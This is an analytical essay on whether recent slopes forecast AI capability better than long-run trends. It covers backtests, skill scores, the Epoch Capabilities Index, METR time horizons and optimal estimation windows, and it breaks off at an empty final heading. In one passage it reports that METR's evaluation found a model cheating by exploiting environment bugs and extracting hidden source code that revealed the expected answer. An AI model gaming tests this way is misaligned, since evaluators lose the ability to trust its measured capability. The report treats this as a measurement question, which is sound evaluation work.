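# Do recent trends improve forecasts of AI capability beyond a stable baseline?

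## The forecasting question: baseline, trend and added value

Forecasting AI capability means estimating how well AI systems will perform at some future date. Researchers use expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and, very often, trend extrapolation, in which they plot a measure of performance against time and continue the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls extrapolation simple but potentially very effective, and uses chess as its main example. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the same paper, most other attempts to forecast AI progress have been less successful, perhaps because few had a target as well measured as a chess rating.

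Extending a trend line requires choosing a slope. A measure may have risen at one average pace for six years and at a faster pace for the last six months, and a forecaster can project either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, shows how this choice affects forecasts of AI agents' time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human professional's working time, that an agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the longer-run pace holds, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster pace persists.

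A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. One that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold. After two years the factors are roughly 11 and 64, so the recent pace matters a great deal if it lasts. Researchers cannot learn whether it tends to last by checking which forecasters were right, because the field lacks resolved forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues point out. But researchers can test forecasting rules on existing data.

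### Four forecasts from six numbers

Take an invented benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score for each AI model. The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached so far. Suppose that at half-year intervals it stands at:

20, 21, 26, 32, 40, 42

The level of the series is its latest value, 42. Its long-run rate is the average change per period over the whole history, (42 − 20) / 5 = 4.4 points per half-year. Its recent slope is the average change per period over a short, stated window of past data ending at the forecast date. The recent slope is 2 points with a one-period window, well below the long-run rate, but (42 − 32) / 2 = 5 points with a two-period window, above the long-run rate. Because the same six values can indicate a slowdown or a speed-up depending on the window, "recent" has no definite meaning until the forecaster states the window. Choosing the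 window is a separate statistical problem.

Two more terms fix what a forecast is. The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster makes it, using only data available by then. The horizon is the distance from the origin to the date in question. One period after the sixth score, the long-run rate gives a forecast of 46.4 and the one-period slope gives 44. Three periods after it they give 55.2 and 48. The disagreement grows with the horizon, so a rule that does little harm over six months can do a lot over three years. (For quantities that grow by doubling, forecasters usually take logarithms first. Steady doubling then becomes a straight line and the same definitions apply.)

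The seventh score is not yet known, so the rules have to be compared on past data. In a backtest, the forecaster makes forecasts from earlier points in the series and scores them on later data. In an expanding-window test, the forecaster starts with the first few values, predicts the next one, adds the true value to the data, and repeats this to the end of the series. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends this set-up for short series. The alternative drops the oldest value each time a new one is added, which leaves little data when the series is short.

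On the invented series, the test can begin at the third score, because with only two scores the long-run rate and the one-period slope are the same number. The first three scores are 20, 21 and 26. The long-run rate is 3, which gives a forecast of 29. The last change was 5, which gives 31. The actual next score is 32. The table repeats this at the next two origins and adds two cruder rules. The historical average predicts the mean of all past scores, and the no-change forecast, also called persistence, predicts that the next score will equal the latest one.

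| Forecast origin | True next score | Historical average | No change | Long-run rate | Recent slope (one period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third score (26) | 32 | 22.3 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Fourth score (32) | 40 | 24.8 | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| Fifth score (40) | 42 | 27.8 | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| MAE | | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| RMSE | | 13.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss, ignoring sign. It is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3.0 points for the recent slope and (3 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3.3 points for the long-run rate. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. It is √((1 + 4 + 36) / 3) = 3.7 points for the recent slope and √((9 + 16 + 9) / 3) = 3.4 points for the long-run rate.

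The two measures rank the rules differently. The recent slope was closer than the long-run rate twice, then missed badly because progress dropped from 8 points to 2 just after the slope had reached its steepest. On this record, a user whose losses are proportional to the size of each error would prefer the recent slope, while a user more worried about a large error would prefer the long-run rate.

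### Three claims about trends

People who say that trends help to forecast AI may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that using any trend at all beats forecasting no change, and even this fails in some fields. Daily exchange rates behave much like what *Simple forecasting models*, a set of notes from Duke University, calls a random walk without drift. In such a series, each step is random and averages zero, so past steps carry no information about the direction of the next one, and the latest value is the best forecast available. Machine-learning researchers have nonetheless published elaborate models for such data without comparing them with a no-change forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues made that comparison for one of these models, a neural network called Autoformer, at horizons from 96 to 720 days. The no-change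 forecast had the lower error at every horizon. At 720 days its mean absolute error was 0.694, compared with the 0.941 that Autoformer's developers had reported for their model.

A frontier series records the best score so far, so it can never fall, and a no-change forecast can be too low but never too high. If models improve at all, adding some positive slope will usually make the forecast more accurate, at least until scores near the benchmark's ceiling. Beating a no-change forecast is therefore little evidence that recent trends in particular are useful.

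Another claim is that recent levels predict better than old averages. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that weather forecasters usually judge a forecast against two naive methods, the average of past conditions (climatology) and the latest conditions (persistence). On a growing series, the average does badly because it pulls the forecast back towards scores that the frontier passed long ago. In the table, its MAE is 13.0, against 5.3 for no change. This is a good reason to start from the latest value, but not to extend the latest slope.

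The main dispute about recent trends in AI is whether a recent slope forecasts better than the long-run rate, which is the relevant baseline. Both rules start from the same level and normally predict growth. They differ only in how much growth they predict, so this is the only one of the three comparisons that isolates what the latest pace adds.

A forecaster can also combine the two rules. Averaging their forecasts at each origin of the invented series gives an RMSE of 3.33, slightly below the long-run rate's 3.37 and clearly below the recent slope's 3.70. A recent slope that forecasts worse than the long-run rate on its own might therefore still improve the forecast when given partial weight.

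### The skill score

A skill score summarizes such a comparison as 1 minus the ratio of the trend forecast's error to the baseline's error. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means that the trend forecast had a larger error than the baseline. With the long-run rate as baseline, the recent slope has a skill of 1 − 3.0/3.33 = 0.10 if the errors are MAEs, and 1 − 3.70/3.37 = −0.10 if they are RMSEs.

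The choice of baseline affects how good the recent slope looks far more than the choice of error measure does. Against a forecast of no change, the recent slope has an MAE skill of 0.44 and the long-run rate has a skill of 0.38. Nearly all of the recent slope's gain therefore comes from predicting any growth at all, which readers could not tell from a study that reported only the 0.44.

Skill scores are also unreliable when there are few forecasts. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) considers two equally good methods whose errors are independent, normally distributed and of the same typical size. Their skill relative to each other should average 0, but for squared errors and N forecasts it averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −2 with three. This happens because the score divides by the baseline's error, which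 is occasionally tiny by chance, making the ratio very large. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two errors, which doesn't have this bias. On the invented series, the difference in MAE favours the recent slope by a third of a point, but with only three forecasts, both the difference and the skill score are very weak evidence.

Luck can also make a method look better than it is. FiLM, another neural network, had a published MAE of 0.669 on the exchange-rate data at the longest horizon, compared with 0.694 for the no-change forecast, which would give it a skill of about 0.04. When Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five new trials, the errors ranged from 0.798 to 0.940, all worse than no change.

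### Why a good fit is not enough

A close fit to past data doesn't show that a curve will forecast well, because a sufficiently flexible curve can fit any data. A fifth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all six invented scores, but it forecasts a seventh score of 8, which is impossible for a series that stands at 42 and cannot fall.

Simple rules have a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of slides for a university time series course, warns that fitted values are often not true forecasts, and uses the long-run rate as an example. If an analyst computes the rate once from all six scores, gets 4.4, and then "predicts" the fourth, fifth and sixth scores with it, the MAE is 2.5, compared with 3.3 when each forecast uses only earlier scores. The 2.5 is lower than the recent slope's 3.0, which reverses the ranking in the table, but only because the analyst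 used a rate that nobody could have known at the time.

Future information can also enter a backtest less visibly, when a whole series is smoothed or rescaled before being split into past and future. Hewamalage and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated random walk, where no method can truly improve on a forecast of no change. They split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one separately, over 50 origins. When they repeated the decomposition at each origin, using only past data, the RMSE was 5.65, much worse than the 3.46 of no change. When they decomposed the full series once, the RMSE fell to 3.12, so the method appeared to beat no change. A backtest on AI data runs the same risk if the publisher of an index has re-estimated its old values in light of newer models.

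The number of origins also matters. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that in a test from a single origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one. In the invented series, the long-run rate misses by 3 at the fifth score and the recent slope misses by 6, but the recent slope is closer at both earlier origins. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast was impressive, but it was a single correct forecast from a single origin.

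Even a careful backtest covers only the kinds of change found in the past data. In statistics, a break is a date when the underlying rate changes. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that if a sudden break comes after the last test date, no way of dividing the old data will reveal it, and the test will badly understate future errors. If the change lasts, the recent slope reflects the new pace once its window contains only data from after the break, while the long-run rate lags for years. But after a temporary spurt, the recent slope projects a pace that has already ended. Which rule does better in a backtest therefore depends partly on how many lasting breaks and temporary spurts the series contains, and most AI series are too short to contain many of either.

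## How AI capability trends are measured

The capability of a real AI model cannot be observed directly, unlike the scores supplied for the invented benchmark in the previous section. Researchers infer capability from votes comparing pairs of models, from test scores, or from the tasks a model completes. Each method produces a series with its own unit and faults, and some of those faults look exactly like a change in the pace of progress.

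### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Several AI leaderboards rate models on the Elo scale used for chess players. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leaderboard on which models play each other at chess, poker and eight other games. On both leaderboards, a statistical model converts wins, losses and ties into ratings.

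That model is usually Bradley-Terry. It gives every competitor a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A competitor with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes all the observed results, taken together, most probable. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, which turns the probability into

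expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. The higher-rated model has an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. Whoever runs the leaderboard therefore has to fix the zero point, and a careless choice can hide progress. Suppose an operator always sets the average rating to 1000, and the leaderboard holds three models at 900, 1000 and 1100. A new model then arrives with a rating of 1300, 200 points above the best of them. The average would now be 1075, so the operator subtracts 75 points from every rating. The top rating rises from 1100 to 1225, which is 125 points instead of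 200, and the old leader drops to 1025 even though it hasn't changed. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this by tying the scale to a group of unchanged models whenever they refresh their ratings.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can distinguish two models only if neither is far too weak or far too strong for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. None of these tests could track progress all the way from the models before GPT-4 to the models after GPT-5.

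The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins such tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has one unknown number, its ability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steeper a benchmark's slope, the smaller the range of ability over which scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. This formula is close to the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

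Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both of their tests. For example, suppose every slope is 1. If model A scores 50% and model B scores 88% on an easy benchmark, B is two units above A. If B scores 12% and model C scores 50% on a hard benchmark, C is two units above B, and therefore four units above A.

No set of values fits the real scores exactly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimizing the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with three scores or fewer. As with Elo, the data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so they fixed both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 has an ability of about 2.65 on that scale and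 about 150 on the public index, which uses a different convention.

The calculation does not use dates, but the frontier still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A rise of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and Ho and colleagues show cases where this fails. Claude models did better than their estimated ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the trend. If the newest tests were mostly about coding, the progress of a developer that specialised in coding would appear to speed up.

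### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models against human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability of success. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve has the form

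probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the probability is 50%, whatever the value of β. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and β controls how fast. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. An agent does not necessarily succeed half the time on every task at its horizon length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

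To cover everything from GPT-2 to current systems, METR had to combine sets of tasks of very different difficulty, which it placed on one scale by how long the tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the range in the original study, from 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours.

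The same fitted curve also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's data as of October 2026, gives a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. Their 80% horizons were 49 and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold because the newer model's curve is flatter. All four estimates have wide confidence intervals, so the difference may be partly noise, but a forecaster who takes the recent slope from these two models gets a much faster growth rate from the 50% horizon than from the 80% horizon.

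Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the context than someone who does the work as a job. Such errors affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. But if the excess is larger for long tasks than for short ones, the measured horizons grow faster than the true ones, and the error is largest for the most recent models.

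### From single models to a frontier series

To track the frontier, a forecaster sorts models by release date and keeps each one that beats every earlier score. The resulting series is flat between records and jumps at each new one. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4's score of 125.7 from March 2023 remains the record until the end of February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reaches 126.7. Five more releases then raise the record to 140.8 by 17 December 2024. Developers work continuously but release models at intervals, so the eleven flat months are not evidence that research stopped.

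These steps make short windows erratic. On 16 December 2024, the frontier in that table had risen by 8.4 points in six months. The next day OpenAI released o1, and the six-month gain became 12.5 points. Three days later it fell to 10.8, because the window now began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had set a record in June. Epoch AI computed these scores later, so the example shows only the arithmetic, not a forecast anyone could have made at the time. Using a longer window or fitting a line through all the record-setting models in the window reduces this problem.

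Keeping only record scores also tends to place the frontier slightly above the true best, because every score contains some error and a model whose error raises its score is more likely to set a record. A constant excess would not affect the slope, but the excess grows when measurements get noisier or when more models enter the comparison each month.

The measured trend also depends on which models are included. In November 2026 METR published a study of AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models, including unreleased ones, had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that from public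 models alone one could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. They may well do so, but an internal model is dated from the end of training, while a public one is dated from its release. If most of the added internal models are recent, this moves recent progress to earlier dates and steepens the slope even if nothing else has changed. The report mentions only one older unreleased model, from 2022.

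### Saturation

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It distorts a trend well before scores reach 100%. Suppose that a model's ability rises by exactly one unit every half-year, starting three units below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 1. By the ECI formula its scores are

5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95

Ability rose at a constant pace throughout, but the gains from one score to the next were 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Progress seems to accelerate if you look only at the first four scores and to slow sharply if you look only at the last four. Forecasts based on the recent slope would have been too low in the first half and too high in the second.

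METR's measure becomes less precise when its tasks are too easy. If a model fails few of the long tasks, the data hardly constrain where the fitted curve crosses 50%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) cites METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower end, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

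Other task sets are saturated too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored so close to perfect on them that the estimate of its 50% time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

### Judges who become stricter

Human ratings have no ceiling of this kind, but the people giving them can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using a log of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from April 2023 to August 2024. In each battle, a visitor compares answers from two models and can choose one, declare a tie, or vote that both are bad. They kept the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed, such as dated snapshots, and checked whether verdicts on the same pair of models changed over time.

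It did. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't explain it, at least not those that the log can identify, since the rise was 1.63 points a month after controls for language, content and difficulty. The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. (The log identifies voters by network address, so "the same voter" is approximate.)

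Comparisons between models were much more stable. During 2024, the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model in each pair did not change, with an estimated trend of 0.00 percentage points a month and a standard error of 0.13. The share fell at first in 2023, but there were few votes.

The consequence for measuring trends is large. Based on the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone tracking progress by that share would have found none. Chen and colleagues also corrected the absolute verdicts by estimating how harsh they were each month from other models' pairs and subtracting that estimate, which cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

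### Changed tasks, corrections and harnesses

Replacing saturated benchmark tasks makes it possible to keep measuring progress, but it can also change the measured trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and measured earlier models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the GPT-4 version. The estimated doubling time for the same set of models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

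In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. An error of this size at the end of a series changes the recent slope much more than the long-run rate. If the estimates double every four months, a six-month window contains 1.5 doublings. Lowering the last value by 20% leaves 1.2, which raises the apparent doubling time from 4.0 to 5.1 months. Over three years, the same correction raises it only to about 4.1 months.

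How evaluators score cheating can change a result much more. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on its standard set-up. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The horizon is lower if cheated attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

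Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, gives it tools and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with another on the day the model came out. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the second harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one deleted it. Both scores are valid, and a user with access to the second harness gets the better performance. But a series that used standard scores through August and the second harness's score in September would include a 37-point increase caused by the change of harness.

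METR's newest measurements need the same caution. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the doubling time is now around 3.6 months. Earlier estimates were near four months. The difference is too small, and the tasks changed too much, to treat the shorter doubling time as evidence of a faster pace.

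Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks excludes such work, so its slope is weak evidence of how quickly models are improving at it.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

Even without measurement artefacts, the ECI frontier rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. People cite the ECI as evidence of steady progress and time horizons as evidence of an explosion. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts ability into time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect fit). It gives a model of ability C a horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.6 and GPT-5 of about 2.6, so the formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 24 minutes for a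 model halfway between them, and 150 minutes for GPT-5.

| Ability | Time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.8 minutes | | |
| 2.1 | 24 minutes | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2.6 | 150 minutes | 127 | 2.7 |

The later step is six times as large as the earlier one in minutes, but the two are equal in ability units or doublings. Every column uses the same models and results, so the data are not enough to determine which column shows the real shape of progress.

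Sceptics also argue that capability has no equivalent of the degree Celsius. A degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, because physics defines temperature independently of any particular thermometer. Test results can rank models, but any stretching or squeezing of the scale that preserves the ranking fits the results equally well. The ECI has equal units only under the assumption that scores follow one particular S-curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-curve could fit nearly as well and would space the models differently.

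Elo ratings have a more consistent unit, since a 100-point gap always means the same odds of winning a contest. But a model that wins ten votes for every one its rival wins is not obviously ten times as useful.

Minutes may be a poor scale for AI progress, though defenders of time horizons can argue that they are a natural unit. People's working time tends to multiply as tasks get harder, so equal steps in difficulty may correspond to equal ratios of time. If each added minute counted equally, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would outweigh all earlier AI research, because it added 7.1 hours to a 50% time horizon that had previously reached 4.9 hours. Hardly anyone believes that. The size of the step in minutes also depends on the success rate chosen, since the same upgrade raised the 80% horizon only from 49 to 70 minutes.

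Capability can also be measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. In a contest to train a small language model faster, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars have a clear meaning, but this figure depends on one task, an assumed wage of $150 an hour and the current price of running the models. A price cut would raise the horizon even if the models were no more capable.

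If the ECI and results on METR's task set speed up at the same date, that is weaker evidence of a break in the trend than it appears. Both combine easier tests with harder ones, and the harder tests that came in with reasoning models may separate those models more sharply than the older tests separated their predecessors. If so, both series would bend at about the same point even if progress were steady. The ECI's slope parameter should correct for this, but only if the assumed S-curve is right.

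Many forecasting questions can still be answered without a unit of capability. "When will an AI model first have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on this task set?" has the same answer whether the chart shows hours or logarithms. "How many months will open models need to match today's best closed model?" doesn't depend on the scale either. Two developers' speeds can also be compared by measuring how long each took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's. But the frontier passes each capability level only once, so to say that it is moving faster now than two years ago, one has to decide that this year's gain is at least as large as the earlier one.

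| Question | If only the zero and the unit change | If the scale is stretched unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is better? | Same answer | Same answer |
| When did the frontier pass a given model? | Same answer | Same answer |
| Is the recent slope above the long-run rate? | Same answer | Can reverse |
| Which forecasting rule had the lower MAE? | Same answer | Can reverse |
| Is one model twice as capable as another? | Can change | Can change |

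The dispute about recent trends centres on how the recent rate of progress compares with the long-run rate, and that comparison can reverse when the scale changes. For example, time horizons of 1, 2 and 3.5 hours at half-year intervals show progress speeding up in hours, with gains of 1 and then 1.5, but slowing down in ratios, which fall from 2 to 1.75. For the next half-year, the most recent slope in hours gives a forecast of 5.0 hours, while the long-run rate gives 4.75. On a logarithmic scale, the recent slope gives 6.1 hours and the long-run rate gives 6.5.

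A backtest can show on which scale a rule forecasts better, provided that all errors are measured in the same unit, but it can't establish the true unit of capability. The wrong scale can put the long-run rate at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose horizons double steadily from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 hours, so the next value is 16. In hours, the recent slope forecasts 12 and the long-run rate forecasts 10.3. The recent slope is closer every time, even though the pace of doubling never changes. On a logarithmic scale, both rules forecast exactly 16.

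## What statistical theory says about using a recent slope

A recent slope is an estimate, from a few observations, of a rate that may have changed. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on how noisy progress is from one period to the next and how much the underlying rate changes. Given these two quantities, simple time-series models give the best length for the period over which to estimate the slope.

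### If the rate is constant

In the simplest model, a score rises each period by a constant rate plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, average zero and have variance s², so s is the size of a typical shock. Shocks are permanent: after an unusually good period, the series continues from its higher level at the old rate. This is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, on a logarithmic scale. (The model allows scores to fall, which a frontier cannot do, so for a frontier it is only an approximation.)

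The forecaster estimates the rate by dividing the rise over the last m periods by m. The result equals the true rate plus the average of the last m shocks, and the average of m independent shocks has variance s²/m. Projecting the slope t periods ahead multiplies that error by t, so its variance becomes t²s²/m. Meanwhile t new shocks arrive, with a total variance of t·s². The old and new shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

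error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

The first term is the variance that would remain even if the true rate were known, and the second is the variance added by estimating the rate. With s = 4 points and a forecast two periods ahead, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 5.7 points if the rate is known, 6.5 with a six-period window, 8.0 with a two-period window and 9.8 with a one-period window. Ten periods ahead, the standard error is 42 points with a one-period window and 21 with a six-period window, so the extra error from using a short window grows with the horizon.

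A slope estimated from a short window can forecast worse than assuming no change. The no-change forecast avoids the estimation error but misses all of the growth, so the slope has the smaller expected squared error only if the true rate is above s/√m. With s = 4, that threshold is 4 points per period for a one-period window and 1.6 for a six-period window. If the true rate is 3 points per period, extending the latest change is worse on average than predicting no growth.

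Forecasters usually have to estimate s as well. Farmer and Lafond show that when forecasters estimate it from the same window, the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes, and the expectation is not finite for three or fewer. Error bars based on a short window therefore tend to be too narrow.

Neighbouring shocks may also be positively correlated, which helps short windows. Farmer and Lafond report good evidence of this in their cost data and derive a version of the formula that allows for it. If the correlation is 0.4 and the typical size of shocks is unchanged, the two-period standard error falls from 9.8 to 9.1 for the one-period window and rises from 6.5 to 7.6 for the six-period window. At 0.5, the highest correlation their model allows, the errors are 8.9 and 7.9, so the longer window is still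 better, but by much less.

### If the rate drifts

Assuming a constant rate is an unfair way to judge recent slopes, because it rules out the changes they are meant to detect. A fairer test lets the rate change each period by a random amount with variance q.

If the rate changed when a fraction f of the window had passed, that fraction of the data reflects the old rate, so the window's average differs from today's rate by f times the size of the change. The window contains about m such changes, each with variance q, and f² averages 1/3 when f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the total difference is therefore about q·m/3, and projecting t periods ahead multiplies this by t², giving t²·q·m/3.

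The part of the error variance that depends on the window is now

t²(s²/m + q·m/3)

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best window = s·√(3/q)

The horizon cancels out, so the same window is best for short and long forecasts. With s = 4, the best window is about 7 periods when q = 1 and about 3.5 when q = 4.

The next table gives the standard error two periods ahead for several windows, with s = 4. It uses the exact sum instead of the approximation m/3 and includes future changes in the rate, which cannot be predicted from any window.

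| Window | Constant rate (q = 0) | Slow drift (q = 1) | Fast drift (q = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 periods | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 periods | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 periods | 6.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 24 periods | 5.9 | 8.3 | 13.2 |

A recent slope improves forecasts if the rate changes a lot relative to the noise, and otherwise makes them worse. A very short window is justified only if the rate is very unstable. At q = 4, the rate typically moves by 2 points every period, half the size of a shock, and the best window still covers three or four periods. A one-period window beats a two-period window only if q is more than twice s², which means the rate typically moves by more than 1.4 times the size of a shock every period.

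Many AI benchmarks are too new to require a choice between a recent slope and the long-run rate. Three and a half years of half-yearly scores contain only seven changes, so if the rate of progress drifts slowly, the best slope estimate uses the whole history and is therefore the long-run rate.

The formula requires a value for q, which is hard to estimate from a short series, but the error changes slowly near the best window. A four-period window is close to ideal for fast drift and only about 3% less accurate than the best window for slow drift. A medium window is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how stable the rate is. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found a similar result in real data on monthly inflation, where windows of 120 to 240 months did best out of a range from 60 to 360.

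### Errors in the latest score

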